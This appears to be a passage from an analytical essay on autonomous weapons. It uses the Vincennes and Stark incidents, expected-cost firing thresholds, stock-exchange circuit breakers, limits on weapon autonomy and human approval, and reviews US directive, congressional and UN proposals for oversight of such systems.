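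The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment querying the area around the airfield after the airliner had moved on. The airliner's pilots also did not answer repeated radio warnings, probably because they were busy after take-off and not listening to the distress frequency. One officer stood up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

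Rogers had told his superior that he intended to shoot at 20 miles, but he let the aircraft pass that point because the ship had detected no radar signals from it that matched a fighter. In about the last half minute before his decision, he heard the false report that it was descending. His air-defence adviser had passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the airliner climbing.

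General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one piece of information would have settled the question. Crowe told reporters that Rogers never got the "clear evidence" he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. By that standard, a crew may fire at an unknown aircraft unless something shows that it is harmless, which puts the burden of proof on the people aboard.

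### A threshold for firing

How sure a crew should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that a contact is hostile, C_w the cost of wrongful fire and C_m the cost of a missed attack. Suppose that firing always stops an attack and that holding fire always lets it succeed. Firing then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_w, and holding fire has an expected cost of q × C_m. Firing costs less when:

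q > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

If we measure the harm of each error by the deaths in the two incidents, the threshold is 290/327, or about 0.89, so the crew should fire only if it is at least 89 percent sure that the contact is hostile. If people could undo 99 percent of the wrongful damage, C_w would fall to 2.9 and the threshold to about 0.07. A bank can freeze a suspicious payment on evidence this weak because it can release the money later.

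| Case | C_w | C_m | Fire if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on flight 655 and the Stark | 290 | 37 | 0.89 |
| 99% of wrongful damage undone | 2.9 | 37 | 0.07 |
| 99% of both kinds of damage undone | 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| A missed attack kills 300 | 290 | 300 | 0.49 |
| The contact is a fighter with one pilot | 1 | 37 | 0.03 |

The threshold is 0.89 whether people can undo none of the damage from wrongful fire and missed attacks or 99 percent of the damage from each. Irreversibility therefore favours holding fire only if the damage from wrongful fire is harder to undo than the damage from a missed attack.

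These numbers are only illustrative. The two death tolls come from particular incidents, and a crew deciding whether to fire can't know them beforehand. The tolls leave out the cost of repairing the Stark, which an early estimate put at $142 million, as well as any retaliation and the possibility that an unanswered attack may encourage others. Comparing them also treats the deaths of a sailor and an airline passenger as equal, although the sailor has accepted some risk and the law gives civilians special protection. Firing may also fail to stop an attack. If it prevents only half the expected deaths, the threshold rises from 0.89 to 0.94.

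The last row of the table is closest to the Stark's situation, because the ship's crew knew the contact was a military jet. Suppose the chance that an Iraqi mission would attack an American warship was 1 in 330. That is well below the threshold of 0.03, so even a count of lives alone would not have justified shooting at every Iraqi jet. But evidence about nine times as likely in an attack as on an ordinary flight would have raised the chance above the threshold. The jet's turn towards the ship and its radar's lock on the Stark may together have been strong enough evidence, though counting lives leaves out the political damage from killing a friendly pilot.

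The crew of the Vincennes needed much stronger evidence. The US Department of Defense lists ten civilian flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day, and eight F-14 patrols from there over the previous eight days. On those figures, an aircraft leaving the airport was about ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14. Even if every F-14 had been on its way to attack, the crew would have needed evidence about 78 times as likely from an F-14 as from an airliner to reach a 0.89 probability of attack.

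The gun battle made an attack more likely, since Iranian fighters had flown during another sea battle that April. But the aircraft's course towards the ship was weak evidence of one, because the Vincennes was only a mile from the centre line of the airliner's assigned route. The strongest evidence was the F-14 code and the reported descent, and both were wrong.

### When waiting pays

The threshold applies to a crew that must decide immediately. A crew that can wait may learn something. Two 1974 economics papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that the possibility of learning more gives value to keeping a choice open, called option value.

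Suppose a dam would be worth $60 million but would flood a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth $100 million or nothing, and a survey next year will show which. Building now yields $60 million, and never building yields $50 million on average. Waiting for the survey and then choosing the better use yields either $100 million or $60 million, an average of $80 million. Waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than $20 million.

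A crew that waits may lose the chance to defend its ship, whereas the dam can still be built after a year's delay. Suppose a crew is 90 percent sure that a contact is hostile, just above the threshold of 89 percent. It can run a thirty-second check that is right nine times out of ten, whether the contact is hostile or harmless. If the check indicates a hostile contact, the crew fires. If not, the probability of a hostile contact falls to 50 percent, so the crew holds fire.

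The risk in the table is the chance that a hostile contact completes its attack during those thirty seconds.

| Choice | Expected deaths from wrongful fire | Expected deaths on the ship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 29.0 | 0 | 29.0 |
| Never fire | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Wait and check, 10% risk | 2.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Wait and check, 80% risk | 2.9 | 27.3 | 30.2 |
| Wait without learning anything, then fire, 10% risk | 29.0 | 3.3 | 32.3 |

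At a 10 percent risk, checking cuts expected deaths by more than two thirds, even though it puts the ship in more danger than firing at once. About half of the 6.3 expected deaths on the ship come from attacks during the wait, and the rest from hostile contacts that the check wrongly clears. Waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 76 percent. If the wait brings no information, even a 10 percent risk is too high.

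If people could undo 99 percent of the wrongful damage, firing immediately would cause the equivalent of 0.29 deaths, less than any form of waiting. This is why a stock exchange can often let a doubtful trade go through and review it afterwards. A check is more valuable when wrongful fire does irreversible damage, but the delay does more harm if missing an attack would also do irreversible damage.

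The Stark's wait resembled the case in the last row of the table. By delaying the radio warning, the officer gave up one way to find out what the pilot intended. The Coontz's crew asked for identification while preparing the ship's weapons, so waiting exposed the ship to less danger.

In thirty more seconds, flight 655 would have gone from roughly ten miles away from the Vincennes to seven. If it had been a fighter with the television-guided missiles Rogers feared, which had a range of up to 13 miles, it could have fired at any time during that wait. A fighter with only ordinary bombs would have had to come within two miles. Rogers didn't know which to expect, so he could not have calculated the risk exactly. But checking the aircraft's altitude would have taken only a few seconds, at little risk.

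### How much waiting different decisions allow

Crews defending against missiles often can't wait long before firing. The first Exocet reached the Stark about two minutes after the pilot launched it from 22.5 miles away. At that speed, a crew that first sees a missile five miles out has less than thirty seconds, so a thirty-second check would be useless. The case for automatic fire is also much stronger if the target really is a missile, because nobody is aboard. But the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed that software can mistake an aircraft for a missile, so the criteria for automatic fire should be narrow enough to exclude a climbing airliner.

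A crew can take some defensive steps, such as releasing decoys or turning the ship, on much weaker evidence than it needs to shoot. If the alarm is false, these steps waste equipment or time but are unlikely to kill anyone. The crew can therefore take them at once while it keeps checking whether to shoot.

Offensive strikes usually leave more time for a decision than missile defence does. If a commander suspects that a building is a weapons depot, the depot will probably still be there tomorrow, and another day of surveillance may show whether families are sheltering inside. A thirty-second delay would do almost no harm, and even a day's delay may do little. But if the target is a mobile launcher preparing to fire, the decision is much closer to missile defence, because waiting could let the launcher kill people or move away.

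Cyber retaliation can usually wait longer still, because striking back does not repair the victim's computers. Disconnecting an infected network can limit the damage, and staff can reconnect it if the alarm was false. An automated defence can reasonably do that at once, but it doesn't need to attack the suspected culprit as quickly. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya about eight months after the attack, and the victims lost no more data because of the delay. Waiting may weaken deterrence, but it gives investigators time to avoid punishing the wrong country. The case for faster action is stronger if a counterattack would stop an intrusion that is still doing damage, or if the intrusion is preparing for a missile attack.

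Fear of losing the ability to retaliate can shorten the time available for any of these decisions. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that have this fear about their nuclear forces to be more willing to accept risky automation. A country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike has time to check an alarm, while one that keeps all its missiles at a few known sites may believe it has only minutes. Making those missiles harder to destroy would give its leaders more time to find out whether an attack was real.

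## Limits that act before damage is done

After the 2010 flash crash, American exchanges made their rules for cancelling trades more predictable. They also added limits that prevent most trades at absurd prices, so fewer would need to be cancelled. Armed forces have more reason to rely on such limits, because they can undo much less damage afterwards.

### How exchanges stop trading

The New York Stock Exchange introduced a market-wide halt after the crash of October 1987. By 2010 a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index could trigger it, but only before 2:30 p.m. On 6 May the Dow hit its low after 2:45, down a little over 9 percent, so the fall was too small and too late to trigger a halt. The rule also applied only to the index, so a single share such as Accenture could fall to a cent without triggering it.

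In June 2010, exchanges began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. But the pause could start only after someone had traded at the bad price. Within days, mistaken trades in Washington Post shares at about twice the market price set off a pause, and the exchange still had to cancel the trades.

Price bands, which began to replace these pauses in April 2013, block bad trades before they happen. For most of the day, a large company's share can trade only within 5 percent of its average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40, the exchange will not carry out a trade below $38 or above $42. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The exchange then reopens trading with an auction, which matches many orders at one price. Because the band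 moves with the average, a share can still lose 20 percent over an afternoon, but it can't drop to a cent in seven seconds.

The market-wide halt now depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7 percent stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent at any hour ends trading for the day.

A rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. Knight Capital, whose faulty router made 4 million trades in 2012, was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule.

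In the formula for expected lasting loss, price bands lower L (the loss from each wrong action) and pauses lower T (the time before someone stops the failing system). A market-wide halt may also lower m (the number of further harmful actions that each harmful action provokes).

### How well the halts have worked

On an average day, a handful of shares hit their price limits. Scharre notes that exchanges had more than 1,000 trading halts on one day in August 2015. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts on 24 August in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. The S&P 500 fell about 5 percent at the opening, too little to trigger a market-wide halt.

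The affected securities were halted nearly three times each on average, so one pause often failed to settle the price. The prices of some funds briefly fell by more than a third, while the shares they held fell much less. Firms that might have bought these funds could not hedge their purchases while some of the underlying shares were halted or had not yet opened. Each halt protected people from trading one security at a bad price, but together the halts made it harder to price others. Exchanges later changed how they reopen paused shares.

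The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. On three of those days the S&P 500 closed lower than it had been when trading stopped, and on 16 March it closed 12 percent down. Each halt gave investors 15 minutes to think, but the news was still bad when trading resumed.

A threshold for halting trading can speed up a fall in prices. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main share index moved 5 percent, and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could prevent it. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading. The fall might have happened anyway, but a publicly known threshold gives people a reason to act before it is reached.

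### Limits on area, time and ammunition

A commander can lower n, the number of chances for error, by limiting where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. A radar-hunting drone that may attack only over a stretch of open sea will not encounter a civilian radar in a city. But an enemy radar just outside the boundary is also safe from the drone, and an enemy who works out the boundary can put more radars beyond it. If the search time is limited, a radar crew may escape by switching off its radar until the drone has to leave.

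These limits work only if the people who set them know who else is in the area, as the loss of the Tornado in 2003 showed. Scharre also warns that a commander may not be able to call back a Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, once it is in the air.

Ammunition limits cap the number of wrong shots in a single failure, which is v × T in the formula. A commander can load fewer missiles or set the system to require approval after two shots. Loading fewer missiles is more dependable, because a software fault can't fire missiles that aren't there. Either limit is dangerous in a large attack. If ten real missiles arrive together and the system may fire only twice on its own, the crew must approve the other eight shots in time.

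The earlier example, in which nobody can repair any of the damage, shows how much such limits could achieve. The system has 100,000 encounters a year and fails in one of every 10,000. In each failure it fires 12 wrong shots, each causing $1 million in damage. Suppose limits on area and time remove 80 percent of the encounters, and an operator, where there is one, refuses nine of every ten wrong shots. The last two columns show the failure rate that would keep the yearly loss at $1.2 million and the number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence.

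| Limits in place | Expected yearly loss | Tolerable failure rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Area and time | $24 million | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Two shots per failure | $20 million | about 1 in 167,000 | 500,000 |
| Area, time and two shots | $4 million | about 1 in 33,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, plus an operator | $0.4 million | about 1 in 3,300 | 10,000 |

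With every limit in place, the software could fail 300 times as often without increasing the loss, and testers could check it in a week at one trial a minute. These numbers are invented, and they depend on the limits still working and the operator really checking when the software fails. The limits do not change r, so any wrong shot that gets through still does its full harm.

### Stopping a weapon in flight

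On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates where a Serbian mobile radar was supposed to be. The weapon had a heat-sensing camera in its nose, and an officer in the jet steered it by remote control. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw a tower, which they soon realised belonged to a church. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away.

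The account comes from Pietrucha (2015), in *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That*. He was an Air Force officer who reviewed the video at the time, and it showed no object anyone could identify as a radar. Two weeks later he led four aircraft whose crews also found a church at their target and ditched their weapons. The crews of four more jets on that mission, forewarned by the earlier case, found a private car and a busload of nuns and brought their weapons home.

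In each case someone had supplied the wrong target before take-off, and the crews corrected the error before it did serious damage. The church stayed intact, and the Air Force lost only a weapon. An abort shortens T enough that the correction comes before the first hit.

Redirecting the bomb worked because the officer had a clear picture, a working link and an empty field nearby. On 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The strike killed three people. The bombs flew to their programmed coordinates, and the crew could not redirect them.

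If every weapon had a link, an enemy could jam it or try to take it over, and someone would have to watch each weapon until it hit. Scharre suggests a less demanding version, in which a satellite-guided bomb steers itself but the crew can watch the target and call off the attack. One person might then supervise several bombs, though not if several attacks had to be called off at once.

Pietrucha took the church incident as evidence that fighters need people in the cockpit. Scharre's reply in War on the Rocks, *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, called his conclusions "deeply flawed". The case shows the value of human judgement in the last few seconds, but the officer was not aboard the weapon and recognised the church on a screen, which someone elsewhere could also have done. Responding from a distance might have taken too long, though. Pietrucha puts the delay in controlling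 a remotely piloted aircraft at up to three seconds, which was all the time the officer had left.

### Asking a person before firing

If a system must wait for approval before each shot, one wrong shot does not automatically lead to another. Scharre compares the person who gives approval to a circuit breaker. His example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. It tracks the incoming round, aims the gun and marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before pressing a button to allow the shot.

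Human approval before each shot can lower both p, the chance of failure, and the number of wrong shots per failure. But approval takes seconds, and there may not be enough time for it during a large attack. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that can switch to a mode in which people supervise but the weapon fires without waiting for their approval. These defences mostly protect bases, ships and vehicles with people nearby, who can disable the weapon by hand. A remote supervisor has to stop it through software, and a hacker who made it fire might also block the order to stop.

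A military could let a system jam, release decoys or send a warning on its own, but require a person's decision before it does something nobody can undo. A ship might first warn an approaching aircraft by radio, then turn and ready its weapons, then jam the aircraft's radar, and fire only if the aircraft keeps coming. If the aircraft is an airliner, the early steps cause a few minutes of confusion. They lower L and raise r, and give the other side a chance to show that it means no harm.

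The early steps carry risks. A radio warning can give away the ship's position, and jamming can disrupt friendly communications or an airliner's navigation. The other side may also misread a step that does no damage. In 2003 an American pilot destroyed a Patriot battery's radar only because it had locked on to his jet. A warning cannot stop a missile, so a ship under missile attack may have to skip most of the sequence.

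Then there is the question of what a drone should do when it loses contact with its operators. Scharre describes three sets of rules:

| Rule | Attacking | Defending itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | only targets a person has already approved | jamming and other non-lethal means |
| Fail-dangerous | only targets a person has already approved | limited lethal force |
| Fail-deadly | any target that meets its criteria | lethal force |

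Under the fail-safe rule, a drone is not allowed to shoot back if an enemy jams its communications link and attacks it. Scharre thinks limited self-defence may therefore be justified, but he sees less need for drones to choose new targets while out of contact. There is reason for even more caution, because an owner can replace a drone lost by wrongly holding fire, but a drone that wrongly fires may kill an aircrew. The case for letting a drone shoot is stronger when it is protecting people.

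### War without a referee

An exchange can stop buyers and sellers at the same moment. Scharre notes that war has no arbiter to call "time out" and concludes that militaries must build their own safeguards.

One side can still break a loop on its own. Suppose each attack by country A's systems provokes an average of 0.9 attacks by country B's, and vice versa. An exchange that begins with one mistaken attack by A then averages ten attacks in all. If A's systems need a person's approval to counterattack, and that person recognises the mistake and refuses, the exchange ends after B's response and the average falls to 1.9 attacks.

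To pause, Country A has to absorb B's response without hitting back. If A has misjudged the situation and B is starting a deliberate war, the pause may leave A without the weapons it needed to defend itself.

### A circuit breaker by treaty

In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a circuit breaker that would stop both sides in combat. They doubt that human oversight is enough, because a commander with minutes to decide may simply approve what the machine recommends. They acknowledge that a market circuit breaker depends on an exchange with authority over every trader and that combat has no equivalent, so they propose using a treaty instead.

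The treaty would define an "escalation metric" to measure how quickly a conflict is growing. It might track the rise in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Every country would have to build the breaker into its autonomous weapons and the AI systems that advise its commanders. If the metric rose too fast, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides. Surveillance and reconnaissance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

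The authors recognise that the breaker could favour an aggressor that achieves its aims without tripping it. Suppose the limit is 1,000 soldiers crossing a border in an hour. An attacker could send 900, seize an island and stop. It could also send 20,000 at once, and the breaker would then restrain the defenders just as they began to respond. The rush to sell in China's stock market in 2016 suggests that a known threshold might tempt a country to do as much as it can before the halt.

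They answer that the metric should register subtler forms of aggression and that defenders should be allowed to respond in proportion. They add that the breaker would keep a skirmish from becoming a wider war, even if defenders suffer short-term tactical defeats.

This answer is incomplete. If defenders may keep fighting, both sides will claim to be defending, and someone or something has to decide within seconds which of them is right. In 2022, governments took until the next day to work out whose missile had probably hit the Polish village of Przewodów. A circuit breaker could also make a defender's tactical defeat permanent, because an attacker who holds an island when the fighting pauses has little reason to leave.

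Measurement is hard even when nobody cheats. A stock index has one published value, but each army counts its own troops in secret and guesses at the enemy's. A count of troops and fronts may also miss what matters most, since a single missile fired at a nuclear command post would barely change the count.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has been cited as a precedent for international cooperation. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that member states declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. But its investigators also found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Software would be harder to inspect than a stockpile, because a country could show inspectors a program with a working circuit breaker and load a different program the next day. To check the software properly, inspectors would need to see how the weapons choose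 targets. Countries would have good reason to refuse, because that knowledge would help an enemy with what Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

Even honest countries might not trust the breaker. Hackers would target a signal that can switch off every autonomous weapon, since anyone who faked it could disarm an opponent. If the weapons ignored signals they could not verify, jamming would keep the breaker from working. Both sides would also have to stop at nearly the same moment, or the side that paused first would take losses until the other stopped.

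A more modest part of the proposal, which avoids most of these problems, is for the Pentagon's AI office to simulate how conflicts escalate and test possible breakers. A country can do this without a treaty, and it might produce better estimates of m, although a simulated opponent may behave differently from a real one.

### What American rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended. If the weapon cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching off its functions.

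The directive sets no numerical limit on the error rate or the consequences of failure. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive doesn't state any. Developers must "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", which correspond to the two halves of the formula.

A number would help only if the rule also defined what was being counted, as the Patriot's two very different error rates showed. The estimate may also be wrong. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

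The directive also doesn't divide weapons by whether people can undo their effects, though parts of it come close. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers, are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target only equipment. This second exemption reflects how little time defenders have rather than how much of the damage they could repair, since an error by one of these systems could still kill an aircrew, as the Patriot's errors did.

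The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, whether or not their damage can be reversed. It exempts both a program that permanently wipes a hospital's records and one that encrypts them with a recoverable key, although other rules may apply.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum's aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if a new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't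 Need an Overhaul* called for clearer terms. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its 3 September deadline.

Simulation and better instruments can make testing faster without making it worse. But a shorter schedule makes it tempting to accept fewer trials than are needed to demonstrate a very low error rate.

### Proposals in Congress and at the United Nations

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The provision is only in the Senate's version. The Pentagon began planning a similar command on 30 September. These plans concern who will buy and test the weapons, and they do not provide an error rate.

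Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a more direct limit in April 2026. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. Before winning a contract, manufacturers would also have to disclose the known ways their systems fail.

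The group bases its five seconds partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars understand the traffic around them. The group concludes from the study that people need at least three seconds to form even a minimal picture and keep improving until about seven. But elsewhere in its paper, the group argues that an operator with ten seconds or less can't properly assess and override a machine. The F-15E crew over Serbia took nine seconds to recognise a church and turn the weapon away while watching a single target. Five seconds may stop a person from approving a shot by reflex, but it's probably too short for much checking.

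Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which governments have set different rules for an irreversible act. In a defence law of December 2024, the US Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither commitment sets an acceptable error rate for machines, because both reserve the decision for people.

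Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. They work by consensus, so a single country can block a result. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that they have not agreed on a definition. Drafts from 2025 would have countries limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and scale where necessary, and keep its use under human judgement and control. Like the American directive, the drafts contained no numerical error rate. The talks in 2026 could only produce recommendations, which the treaty's members are due to consider at a review conference in November.
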